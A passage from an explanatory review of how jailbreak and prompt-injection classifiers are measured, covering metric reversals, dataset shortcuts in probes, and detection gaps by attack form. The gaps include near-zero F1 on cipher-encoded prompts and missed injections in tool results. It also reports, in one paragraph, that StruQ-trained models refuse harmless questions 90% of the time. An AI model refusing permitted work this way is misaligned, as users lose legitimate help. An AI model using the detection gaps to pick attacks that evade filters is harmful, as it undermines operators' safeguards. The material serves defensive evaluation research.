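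Items that one classifier cannot process are easier to overlook. Suppose 900 harmful prompts are short and 100 are very long, and an older classifier can read only 20 of the long ones. It catches 95% of the short prompts and 8 of those 20 (40%), for a recall of 863/920 = 93.8%. A newer classifier reads everything and catches 96% of the short prompts and 50% of the long ones, for a recall of 91.4%. The newer classifier is better on both kinds of prompt but appears worse overall, because the tester excluded the 80 unread long prompts from the older classifier's total.

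How to count those 80 prompts depends on what the operator's system does when the classifier fails. If the system lets them through, they count as misses, and the older classifier's recall is 86.3%. If the system blocks them, they count as caught, but any harmless prompts that the classifier cannot read then count as false alarms.

### Precision and F1 can reverse on the same items

Using the same items is not enough for precision or F1. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*, treat both as ratios of two sums. Precision is already in that form, and F1 can be rewritten as

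F1 = 2 × correct flags / (harmful items + all flags)

Accuracy divides by the number of items and recall by the number of harmful items, both of which the tester fixes. Precision and F1 divide by totals that include the classifier's own flags, so two classifiers can give the same subgroup different weights. (Yuan and colleagues were interested in a related problem in training, where averaging F1 over single examples can amount to optimizing accuracy.)

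In the following example, plain prompts and role-play prompts each include 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless items:

| Prompts | Classifier | Flags | Correct flags | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | C | 100 | 90 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Plain | D | 95 | 90 | 94.7% | 92.3% |
| Role-play | C | 50 | 10 | 20.0% | 13.3% |
| Role-play | D | 400 | 90 | 22.5% | 36.0% |
| All | C | 150 | 100 | 66.7% | 57.1% |
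| All | D | 495 | 180 | 36.4% | 51.8% |

D has higher precision and F1 than C on both kinds of prompt, but lower precision and F1 overall. Four fifths of D's flags are on role-play prompts, where both classifiers are often wrong, compared with a third of C's.

Pooled precision is still useful to anyone who has to review the flags, since nearly two thirds of D's flags are false alarms. But it is misleading as a ranking of the classifiers' abilities, because D catches 180 of the 200 harmful prompts and C catches only 100. Recall ranks them correctly for catching attacks, though D's extra catches come with a higher false-positive rate (15.8%, compared with 2.5% for C).

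### What pooled AUROC compares

AUROC compares every harmful item with every harmless one. In a pooled test set, many of these pairs combine a harmful item from one subgroup with a harmless item from another. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, split the pooled AUROC accordingly:

pooled AUROC = Σ_g Σ_h u_g × v_h × AUROC(g, h)

Here u_g is subgroup g's share of the harmful items, v_h is subgroup h's share of the harmless items, and AUROC(g, h) is the probability that a random harmful item from g scores above a random harmless item from h. The terms with g = h are the AUROCs within each subgroup. With two subgroups, the formula has four terms, two within subgroups and two across them. *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (2023) gives the same formula for this case, with the weights written as counts of pairs.

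As the number of datasets grows, pairs of items from different datasets soon dominate the pooled AUROC. With ten datasets of equal size, each half harmful, only 10% of the harmful-harmless pairs come from within one dataset. A dataset that contains only harmful or only harmless items has no such within-dataset pairs. In Harsh and colleagues' benchmark, for instance, every harmful request from HarmBench is compared with harmless web text.

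Kallus and Zhou use COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, to show how much these terms can matter. They trained a model to rank people who did not reoffend within two years above people who committed a violent offence. The AUROC was 0.737 among Black defendants and 0.701 among white defendants, so the model looked slightly more accurate for Black defendants. But when a Black defendant who did not reoffend was paired with a white defendant who did, the model ranked the Black defendant higher only 60% of the time. With the races swapped, the figure was 81%, a gap that the within-group AUROCs did not reveal.

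### Perfect in each group, 0.75 overall

Suppose half of a test set is in English and half in Zulu, half of the prompts in each language are harmful, and a filter gives these scores:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Zulu | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Within each language, every harmful prompt scores above every harmless one, so the AUROC is 1. The pooled data has four equally common kinds of pair, each with one harmful and one harmless prompt. The filter correctly orders the two within-language kinds, as well as pairs of a harmful Zulu prompt and a harmless English one. It misorders pairs of a harmful English prompt and a harmless Zulu one, so the pooled AUROC is 0.75.

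A second filter with an AUROC of 0.80 for every kind of pair would have a higher pooled AUROC than the first, although it is worse in both languages. This is a full Simpson reversal, with both filters scoring the same items. It happens whenever Zulu makes up between about 28% and 72% of the test set, if half the items in each language are still harmful.

The low pooled score does point to a real problem. An operator with one threshold for all prompts can't use the first filter's perfect ordering within each language. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter flags every Zulu prompt and no English ones. An operator who first detects the language, then uses a threshold of 0.15 for English and 0.85 for Zulu, would make no errors.

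### No skill in either group, 0.90 overall

The opposite distortion arises when datasets differ in their share of harmful items. Suppose a test set joins two datasets of equal size, one 90% harmful and the other 10% harmful. A program scores every item in the first dataset 1 and every item in the second 0. It cannot tell harmful items from harmless ones within either dataset, so its AUROC on each is 0.5.

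| Harmful item from | Harmless item from | Share of pairs | Credit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset | Second dataset | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | 1 |
| First dataset | First dataset | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% | 0.5 (tie) |
| Second dataset | Second dataset | 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% | 0.5 (tie) |
| Second dataset | First dataset | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.81 + 0.045 + 0.045 = 0.90. A real classifier with an AUROC of 0.85 for every kind of pair would rank below this program. Many safety benchmarks combine datasets with even more extreme harmful shares, such as WildJailbreak at 91% and Enron at 0%. A classifier can benefit without seeing a dataset's name, because length, topic or formatting can reveal which dataset an example came from.

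Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, found a milder version of this in uncertainty scores, which estimate how likely a model's answer is to be wrong. They tested the scores on four sets of questions about audio, images and video. The share of correct answers ranged from about 40% on the open-ended set to over 80% on the image set, so an uncertainty score could achieve a higher pooled AUROC just by being lower on image questions.

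| Uncertainty score | Model answering | Pooled AUROC | Mean of the four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Volume (how far apart repeated answers are) | Gemini | 0.637 | 0.602 |
| Average grounding (how well the reasoning matches the input) | Gemini | 0.612 | 0.610 |
| Self-Probing (the model's own estimate) | MiniCPM | 0.698 | 0.656 |
| Combined score from the reasoning | MiniCPM | 0.650 | 0.660 |

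For both models, the order of the scores changes between the two columns. The scores differ by less than one point in the last column, so they are best treated as tied there, but the pooled AUROC shows leads of more than two and almost five points. Both columns are averages, so the score that lost its lead is not necessarily worse in all four sets.

Ghinassi and colleagues prefer the mean of the four sets for this reason. They still use pooled results for some comparisons between two methods, arguing that the cross-set component is common to both and largely cancels. That argument calls for caution, because in their own results pooling adds 3.5 points to Semantic Volume and almost nothing to average grounding.

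### Changing the mixture

In November 2026, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, asked when one score beats another for every possible mixture of groups. They kept the scores and labels within each group fixed and varied only the groups' shares. The gap between the two pooled AUROCs is then

gap = Σ_g Σ_h q_g × q_h × π_g × (1 − π_h) × d(g, h) / (p × (1 − p))

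where q_g is group g's share of all items, π_g is the share of its items that are positive (harmful, for a safety classifier), p is that share in the whole mixture, and d(g, h) is the first score's AUROC(g, h) minus the second's. Because the group shares multiply each other, the gap can be positive for each group alone and negative for a mixture of them, as with the English and Zulu prompts.

Movahhedrad and colleagues proved that also testing every pair of groups does not, in general, rule this out. For any number of groups K and any smaller number m, there are two scores such that the first is perfect within every group and beats the second on every mixture of up to m groups, but loses to it on an equal mixture of all K.

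Their construction extends the language example. The first score separates harmful from harmless examples perfectly within each group, but ranks examples from different groups almost entirely by group. If half of each group is harmful, its pooled AUROC is ½ + ½ Σ q_g², where q_g is group g's share of the examples. This is 1 for a single group, 0.75 for two equal groups and 0.667 for three. The second score has the same AUROC, 17/24 or 0.708, for every mixture. The first score therefore has the higher AUROC in each of the three groups and on every mixture of two, but the lower one when all three are equally common. With ten equal groups, the first score's AUROC would be 0.55.

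Movahhedrad and colleagues also proved that checking all mixtures is coNP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case when there are many groups. An exact check is practical with four groups, and they ran one on 35 uncertainty scores for 11,019 answers that Stable LM 2 12B, a small language model, gave on four question-answering tasks. They split the answers in two, used one half to pick the winner of each of the 595 pairs of scores on an equal mixture of the tasks, and used the other half to check the result.

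In the second half of the data, 239 of the winners led in all four tasks. For 66 of them (28%), the loser had the higher pooled AUROC on some mixture of the tasks. One winner, which was based on the probability of the model's answer, led by at least 1.4 points in every task but lost by 7.9 points on one mixture. Starting from equal shares of each task, moving about 17% of the items to other tasks was enough to put it one point behind.

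The 28% comes from uncertainty scores, so it does not estimate how often rankings of safety classifiers reverse. It also counts a pair if any mixture reverses it, including mixtures that no operator would meet. The reversals also depend on how answers are labelled. One task counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference text exactly. Of 62 such reversals in the first half of the data, only 13 held up in the second half under all three ways of labelling the answers. All the reversals in the data already appeared on mixtures of two tasks, so the three-group case remains theoretical.

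A second experiment found far fewer reversals. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared four confidence scores for an image classifier on pictures with added noise, blur and other damage. They compared the scores in pairs at three levels of damage, which gave 18 comparisons. In 15 of them, the same score won in all four families of damage and in every mixture of those families. When they divided the damage into 15 types, the same score won in every type in 14 comparisons. Ten of those wins held for every mixture, one reversed by at least five points for some mixture, and three remained undecided.

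### Ways to prevent AUROC reversals

Movahhedrad and colleagues replaced each score in the language-model data with its rank within the task, and all 66 reversals disappeared. After this change, an item ranks high only if its score is high compared with others in the same task. They also proved that if each method has the same distribution of scores in every group, a method that wins within every group wins on every mixture of the groups.

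A safety filter could do the same for languages, which a program can usually detect. It would be much harder for attack forms, because the filter would have to identify the type of jailbreak before ranking the prompt. Ranking within groups also discards information. If most ciphered prompts are harmful and almost no cooking questions are, a filter should score the ciphered prompts higher, but ranking within each group would remove that difference.

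Another option is a metric that averages over single items. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) compares AUROC with two such metrics, the Brier score and log loss, whose totals can be broken down by subgroup. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the filter's score and the label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), so the no-reversal proof for recall also applies to it. However, both metrics treat the filter's scores as probabilities, so they penalise an overconfident filter even if it orders the prompts perfectly. Most of the filters that Liu and colleagues tested were overconfident.

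### When the pooled answer is the right one

The choice between pooled AUROC and the macro average of within-group AUROCs depends on how the operator will use the scores. If one threshold applies to all traffic, comparisons across groups matter, and the macro average would hide a problem like the one with the Zulu prompts. The macro average is the better summary when each language or product has its own threshold, because then only the ordering within each group matters. The share of harmful prompts in each group matters too. Treating ciphered prompts as suspicious should count in a filter's favor if they are more often harmful in live traffic, but not if that difference exists only because someone combined a set of attacks with a set of office emails.

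An operator can detect both distortions by measuring recall and the false-positive rate in each subgroup at the threshold they will use. At a threshold of 0.5, the language filter and the program that recognises datasets both flag everything in one group and nothing in the other. The within-group AUROCs distinguish the two cases. If they are 1, a separate threshold for each group would solve the problem, but if they are 0.5, no threshold will help.

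When two classifiers are tested on fixed test sets with different mixtures of subgroups, recall within each subgroup is a better guide than pooled recall. The classifiers did not cause the difference in mixture, so it should not affect how they compare. Live traffic is more complicated, because a new filter can change what attackers send.

Suppose an operator replaces classifier A with classifier B, and the next month's 1,000 harmful requests include 800 jailbreaks instead of 100. Missed requests rise from 105 to 406. If a jailbreak happened to spread on social media that month, B was still the right choice, since A would have missed 490 of the same requests. But if attackers turned to jailbreaks because of something B did, such as showing users which words had triggered a block, the switch to B caused the extra misses. Comparing the classifiers separately on direct requests and jailbreaks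 would hide that effect.

The counts are the same in both cases, so they can't show which explanation is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point with birth control pills, which can cause blood clots but also prevent pregnancy, itself a cause of clots. Comparing only women with the same pregnancy status would not give the pill's total effect, because the pill changes that status. In Simpson's example the treatment did not change anyone's sex, so the separate results for men and women are the right ones.

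An operator can get better evidence by running both classifiers on the same live requests while only one of them blocks. Both classifiers then see the same mix of requests, but this does not measure how attackers would react to the classifier that isn't blocking. Randomly assigning each account to one of the two classifiers does measure this. The right outcome to compare is then the pooled number of harmful replies per account, although attackers who share tips or use several accounts will blur the difference.

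## Classifiers that recognise the dataset instead of the attack

In the example with two datasets, one 90% harmful and the other 10%, a program could reach a pooled AUROC of 0.90 just by recognising which dataset each item came from. A classifier trained on a pooled benchmark can learn to do much the same thing without anyone intending it. The usual check, a random split into training and test items, does not reveal this.

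### How the shortcut arises

In Fomin's benchmark, every item in the Mosscap dataset is an attempt to get a password out of a chatbot, and every one starts with the same instruction, which tells the chatbot that the password is "LIGHTHOUSE". Every item in the Enron dataset is a harmless office email. If a developer trains a classifier on these two datasets alone, the rule "flag anything that contains LIGHTHOUSE" will label practically every training item correctly.

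The developer then tests the classifier on a random fifth of the items, kept out of training. These also come from Mosscap and Enron, so the rule works on them too, and accuracy is close to 100%. But the classifier would miss the same attack on a chatbot with a different password, and it would pass an email containing a prompt injection. Five-fold cross-validation has the same flaw. It splits the items randomly into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four, so every part contains items from both datasets.

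With 18 datasets, many features together can identify the harmful ones, though no single word identifies them all. The shortcut is easiest when a dataset has only one label, because then anything that identifies the dataset predicts the label. A dataset with both labels can also contain shortcuts if its harmful and harmless items differ in some incidental way. In Fomin's version of BIPIA, for example, every injection comes at the end of the email, code or table.

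Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, found that an instruction's position in the prompt can become a shortcut for deciding whether to reject it. They gave prompts made of two harmless exam questions to chat models trained to reject injected instructions. The original Llama-3 model refused the second question 4% of the time. After training with a defence called StruQ, it refused the second question 90% of the time and the first only 6%.

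### Leaving a whole dataset out

Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes the advantage a classifier gains by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. The tester trains the classifier on all the datasets but one, measures its performance on the one left out, and repeats this for every dataset. When Mosscap is left out, for example, the classifier cannot learn from it to label prompts containing LIGHTHOUSE as harmful.

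Researchers in other areas of machine learning already used this procedure before Fomin applied it to prompt attacks. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) had earlier kept nine datasets out of training, but as one fixed group with only 376 harmful prompts. Holding out each dataset in turn gives a result for each, but requires training a new classifier every time. That takes minutes for a probe and could take a prohibitive amount of compute for a large fine-tuned model.

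Fomin trained linear probes on the activations of four language models. Two of the benchmark's 18 datasets were so similar that Fomin merged them, which left 17 to hold out.

| Language model | AUROC in cross-validation | AUROC with each dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

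Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the two scores for Qwen-3.5-2B differ by 16.9. The four probes score about the same in cross-validation, but their held-out scores span nine points.

Six of the datasets come with official test sets. The Llama-3.1-8B probe had an AUROC of 0.997 on these test sets, so they revealed the problem no better than cross-validation did. The next table shows the probe's accuracy on each official test set when it was trained on the rest of that dataset and the other datasets, and its accuracy when the whole dataset was held out of training. The two columns use different samples of each dataset, so small differences mean little.

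| Dataset | Official test set | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and injections) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (injections) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (injections) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The small drop on SafeGuard means what the probe learned from the other datasets carried over. It carried over much less to HarmBench, where the probe caught 42.8% of the harmful requests, compared with 90.8% on AdvBench, another set of plain harmful requests.

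A probe's success on a held-out dataset can also depend on the language model. InjecAgent contains attacks planted in the results that an AI agent gets from its tools. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of these attacks and the one on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none, although both had near-perfect scores in cross-validation. Two probes on the larger Llama-3.3-70B caught fewer than the probe on Llama-3.1-8B, with 28.7% for one on a middle layer and 64.8% for one on the last layer.

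Accuracy on BIPIA also depended heavily on the layer. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was 63.1% with the last layer and 7.9% with a lower one. Fomin chose the layers for the Gemma and Qwen models by their overall held-out accuracy, which makes those models' results slightly too favourable. A developer facing a new kind of attack could not choose the layer that way.

### Why easy harmless datasets shrink the gap

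The probe on Llama-3.1-8B correctly classified 99.6% of Dolly and 98.0% of OpenOrca, two sets of ordinary instructions, when each was held out. Cross-validated accuracy could therefore exceed held-out accuracy by at most 0.4 points on Dolly and 2.0 on OpenOrca. The two datasets make up 19% of the benchmark, so they pull the average gap towards zero. Without them, held-out accuracy falls from 81.8% to 77.9%. They also supply more than a third of the harmless items, so they account for more than a third of the harmful-harmless pairs that the pooled AUROC compares.

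These datasets are easy partly because similar ones stay in the training data. When Fomin holds out Dolly, the probe still trains on OpenOrca and two other collections of everyday prompts. About a tenth of the benchmark's prompts, all harmless, are exact copies of prompts in another dataset, so some of the "unseen" prompts were in the training data.

Fomin found a weighted gap of 12.5 points, with a range of 3.4 to 22.2, on five datasets that contain both labels, excluding BIPIA because it is nearly all malicious. The gap therefore does not come only from datasets with a single label.

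### The held-out AUROC is pooled too

Like other pooled AUROCs, the 0.912 is based mostly on comparisons between items from different datasets. Fomin's dataset sizes imply that both items come from the same dataset in only about 2% of the harmful-harmless pairs. Within the six datasets that contain both labels, the AUROC ranges from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on SafeGuard.

Each held-out dataset also has its own probe. In the other 98% of pairs, different probes scored the harmful and harmless items, and their scores may not be on the same scale. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) warns that pooling scores in this way can badly bias the AUROC.

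*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) explains one cause of bias in tests on left-out data. Leaving out harmful items lowers the harmful share of the training data, and many models then give lower scores to everything, including the harmful items left out. Leaving out harmless items has the opposite effect. When Austin and colleagues left out one item at a time from random data, logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.23, when a fair result would be 0.5. The bias is smaller when more items are left out at once.

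In Fomin's benchmark, the training data is 41% harmful when Mosscap is held out and 52% harmful when Dolly is held out. Bias from this difference would make the held-out AUROC too low and exaggerate the gap. Fomin gave the two labels equal total weight in training, which should prevent most of this bias, but the probes' scores could still differ in scale for other reasons.

Computing an AUROC for each dataset and then averaging them avoids the problem. *Latent Undertow* (2026) did this in a larger version of the experiment, with 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts. The best type of probe had a mean AUROC of 0.918 over the seven datasets with both labels, compared with 0.998 on data from familiar sources, so a gap of about eight points appears even without pooling. Accuracy varied far more between held-out datasets (a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points) than between the parts of a random split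 (about one point).

### Thresholds set on familiar data

Some of the lost accuracy comes from using a fixed threshold. Fomin used 0.5 throughout, but the best threshold for a held-out dataset ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA and Deepset to 0.73 on Jayavibhav. A developer can't find the best threshold for a new dataset without labelled examples from it.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) show how recognising the dataset can cause false alarms on harmless traffic. They trained linear probes on several datasets, including Dolly, and set the threshold to flag 5% of a separate sample of Dolly prompts. On real users' harmless prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, the probes flagged 12% to 26%, depending on the language model. When they set the threshold on ToxicChat instead, false alarms fell to about the intended level, but the probes also detected fewer jailbreaks. For the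 Llama-2 probe, mean recall over twelve kinds of jailbreak dropped from 95% to 71%.

Training on Dolly is only part of the explanation. A filter that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability also flagged 12% to 17% of the real prompts, even though it had not learned from any Dolly prompts. Dolly's tidy instructions are also unlike much of what people type into a chatbot.

### What the probes pick up

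Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. A sparse autoencoder is a model that rewrites activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, with each number meant to stand for one concept. With raw activations, the classifier's accuracy was 89.1%.

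This result shows that the information needed for the shortcut is there, but not that the safety probe uses it. Office emails and password games differ in content, so any good representation of text should tell them apart. Fomin therefore examined how much the safety probe's weights depend on single datasets. If w_j is the weight on feature j after training on everything, and w_j(−i) is the weight after training without dataset i, the feature's retention is

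r_j = min over i of w_j(−i) / w_j

A retention near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5, which applied to 14 (28%) of the 50 features with the largest weights. The share falls to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and rises to 56% with one of 0.7. One of the 14 features was much more active on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so it looked like a real sign of an attack, but it kept only 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out.

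Deleting these shortcut features changed the mean held-out AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

None of the seven repairs that Fomin tried closed the gap either:

| Repair | Change in held-out performance |
|---|---|
| Deleting 22 shortcut features (on Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 points |
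| Training the probe so that a second classifier cannot identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Balancing harmful and harmless items within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Giving more weight to small datasets (mild version) | −0.5 |
| Giving equal weight to each attack category | −0.8 |
| Giving more weight to small datasets (strong version) | −1.0 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |

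The last repair removed the directions in the activations that identify the dataset. This raised accuracy on LLMail, a set of email injections, by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions changed performance by only 0.02 points on average, so the directions that identify the dataset also help to recognise attacks. Fomin's tuning was limited, so a better version of one of these methods might still work.

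### Phrasing and trigger words

Controlled changes to the text give more direct evidence of what a probe has learned. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *False Sense of Security*, a study in the Findings of ACL 2026, trained probes on seven language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each probe learned from one harmless dataset (Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions) and one harmful dataset (either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions). That gave 14 probes, with these accuracies:

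| Test data | Label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unused items from the training datasets | both | 98.8% to 100% |
| Dolly | harmless | 79.2% to 95.2% |
| AdvBench | harmful | 0.4% to 43.4% |
| HarmBench | harmful | 0% to 30.5% |

A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored between 84% and 100% on data from familiar sources, usually above 95%. A classifier can therefore score almost perfectly on such data without understanding harm.

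Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original datasets had caught at least 98.6% of the harmful prompts in them, but they also flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless rewrites. When GPT-4o rephrased the AdvBench and HarmBench rewrites so that they no longer sounded like the original requests, the false-positive rate fell to between 0% and 17%. The content was harmless both times, so the probes were reacting largely to the phrasing. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts, such as the question about killing a Python process.

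Three of the language models were right on at least 96.5% of the HarmBench and AdvBench requests when asked directly whether each prompt was harmful. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harm but the probes fail to use that knowledge. But they did not report how the models judged the harmless rewrites, so it isn't clear that the models would have passed the same test.

The failure persisted when Wang and colleagues changed the layer or the type of classifier, and they consider it inherent to probing. However, their probes learned from only two datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B, they report recall of 15% to 42% on AdvBench and 8% to 29% on HarmBench. Fomin's probe for the same model, which learned from 16 datasets at a time, reached 91% and 43%. The studies differ in other ways, but more varied training data probably explains much of the improvement.

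Probe design can also make a large difference. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on known jailbreak methods absent from the training data. A simple linear probe missed 70.5% of these jailbreaks, while the more elaborate probe they selected missed 2.4%. The selected probe still missed many requests rewritten as stories, another unfamiliar form of attack.

### What a held-out dataset cannot test

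A classifier that relies on a shortcut can still pass a test on a held-out dataset if the shortcut also works there. *The Illusion of Intent* examined probes with near-perfect scores across datasets and removed the most predictive words from the prompts. AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10, which means the probes usually scored harmful prompts lower than harmless ones. Some drop was inevitable, because removing words can also remove the harm. But a probe with no useful signal would score about 0.5, so the reversal suggests that the remaining words pushed the probes' scores in the wrong direction.

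Datasets made in similar ways are especially likely to share shortcuts. When Fomin held out AdvBench, the probe still trained on HarmBench, whose requests produce similar activations. When Fomin held out both, recall on the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Holding out whole categories of attack is therefore a stricter test, although recall on LLMail rose by 9.9 points when Fomin also held out the other two injection datasets.

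*ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) screens datasets for overlap before using them. It measures how many prompts share a run of 13 words with another source, and how close each prompt is in meaning to its nearest match in another source. Fourteen sources passed both checks. These checks catch copied or closely related prompts, but two datasets can share a template or writing style without sharing 13 words in a row.

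Outsiders usually cannot run a leave-one-dataset-out test on a finished classifier, because they would have to retrain it. They often don't know which datasets it was trained on, either. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tried to check whether prompt injection detectors had trained on the benchmarks used to test them, and found only two with enough published information to audit. For one of them, PIGuard, the audit searched the training data for the opening characters of the benchmark's attacks. This search finds only verbatim copies, so it gives a minimum for the overlap.

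Evaluators can also write new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared classifiers' accuracy on 1,300 published prompts and 145 new ones. Every classifier did worse on the new prompts. The smallest drop was 6.5 points, for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, while Nemotron-Safety-8B fell from 64.8% to 24.1%. However, the new prompts set their requests in professional contexts, while the published ones were openly harmful, so some of the drop reflects harder prompts rather than familiarity with the old ones.

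Both kinds of test use a fixed set of prompts, but an attacker can keep changing a prompt that fails. Fomin warns that a classifier with a small gap between cross-validation and held-out results may still be vulnerable to attacks designed to evade it, and recommends testing for such attacks separately.

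## Where measured detection drops: attack form, harm category, language and requests the model would answer

Most operators use a classifier that someone else trained, so they need to know which harmful requests it misses as it stands. Researchers have divided test sets by attack form, by harm category, by language, and by whether the chatbot would have answered the request anyway. They have found large differences in detection for every division except language, where the evidence is limited.

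### Attack form

Fomin tested two of Meta's classifiers alongside the probes. Llama Guard 3 is designed to detect harmful content, and Prompt Guard 2 is designed to detect the tricks used in jailbreaks and prompt injections. The table compares each classifier's recall with that of the Llama-3.1-8B probe, with the probe's threshold set to match that classifier's false-positive rate. The probe's results come from datasets held out of its training.

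| | Prompt Guard 2 | Probe | Llama Guard 3 | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 36.7% | 45.8% | 97.4% | 63.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 55.6% |
| Injections in emails, code and tables | 37.3% | 20.5% | 27.4% | 60.4% |
| Attempts to extract a password | 100.0% | 11.5% | 15.2% | 54.1% |
| False-positive rate | 0.4% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

Llama Guard catches almost all the plain requests and fewer than a third of the jailbreaks. Prompt Guard catches more jailbreaks but misses most plain requests. Which of the two has the higher recall on a mixture of plain requests and jailbreaks depends on the share p of plain requests:

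Llama Guard: 28.9% + 68.5% × p

Prompt Guard: 48.5% − 11.8% × p

Prompt Guard and Llama Guard each catch 45.6% when plain requests make up p = 19.6 / 80.3 = 24.4% of the two groups combined. Llama Guard leads when the share is higher. In Fomin's benchmark it is about 23%, so Prompt Guard leads by 45.8% to 44.8%. Another 100 plain requests would put Llama Guard ahead.

Across all four kinds of attack pooled together, Prompt Guard's recall is about 55% and Llama Guard's is about 26%. Plain requests are only 2% of that mixture, so Llama Guard's near-perfect result on them has almost no effect on its pooled recall.

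Llama Guard also raises more than seven times as many false alarms as Prompt Guard, which gives it an advantage when their recall is compared. If an operator raised Llama Guard's threshold until it flagged only 0.4% of harmless prompts, its recall could only fall, and it would need a larger share of plain requests to beat Prompt Guard. Lowering the probe's false-positive rate from 3.0% to 0.4% cut its recall on jailbreaks from 55.6% to 20.4%. Fomin writes in the introduction that probes outperform both of Meta's classifiers on injections at matched false-positive rates, but at 0.4% the probe catches 20.5% of the injections and Prompt Guard catches 37.3%.

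Some of the low figures arise because a classifier was not designed to detect the requests it missed. A request for a chatbot's password contains no harmful content, so Llama Guard is unlikely to flag it. Prompt Guard's perfect score on those requests may overstate its ability, since it could flag them all by recognising the LIGHTHOUSE instruction they share. A third classifier, ProtectAI's prompt-injection detector, caught none of the plain harmful requests, which it was not built to find. Its more serious failure was catching only 8% of the injections hidden in other material, since detecting injections is its purpose.

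A larger comparison found even sharper drops on requests written in code. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 safety classifiers on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts covering nine kinds of harm and ten attack strategies. One strategy encodes the request, for example with a simple letter-substitution cipher. The table gives the F1 of five of the classifiers:

| Classifier | All prompts | Encoded prompts |
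|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-8B | 91.2% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 88.4% | 43.5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.3% | 48.4% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.1% | 55.0% |

PolyGuard-8B has the highest F1 of all 18 models on the full set, but its F1 on encoded prompts is 4.6%. If it raised no false alarms on those prompts, it caught about one harmful prompt in forty. Llama Guard 3 ranks twelfth on the full set and first on encoded prompts, excluding two ShieldGemma models whose listed results are identical, probably because of a copying error.

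The reference labels for encoded prompts are less certain than the others. Three language models voted on each label, and a model that could not decode a prompt may have called it safe. Chatbots may also fail to decode these prompts, in which case a classifier that misses them does no harm. But when Wu and colleagues tested the classifiers on the replies to encoded prompts, YuFeng-XGuard-8B's F1 was 35.2%, compared with 86.1% on all replies. Part of that drop could come from a smaller share of harmful replies, which tends to lower F1.

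The mixture also complicates another of their findings. The average F1 of the 18 classifiers was 75.8% on prompts, 70.5% on final replies and 66.3% on reasoning traces, the notes that some models write before answering. About 57% of the prompts are harmful, compared with 45% of the replies and 46% of the traces. A program that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 73% on prompts, 62% on replies and 63% on traces. The difference in harmful share may therefore explain most of the gap between prompts and replies, but it can't explain the gap between replies and traces, where the shares are almost equal.

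### Harm category

A classifier can have high accuracy in a harm category just because most of the test items there are harmless. In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) sent harmful Arabic prompts to three Arabic-language chatbots. Two experts labelled 1,440 of the replies, 120 in each of 12 categories, and a third settled disagreements. The first column of figures gives the accuracy of a program that calls every reply safe.

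| Category (harmful replies out of 120) | Always "safe" | Llama Guard 4: accuracy | Llama Guard 4: recall | Qwen3Guard: accuracy | Qwen3Guard: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex-related crimes (33) | 72.5% | 73.3% | 12.1% | 77.5% | 100.0% |
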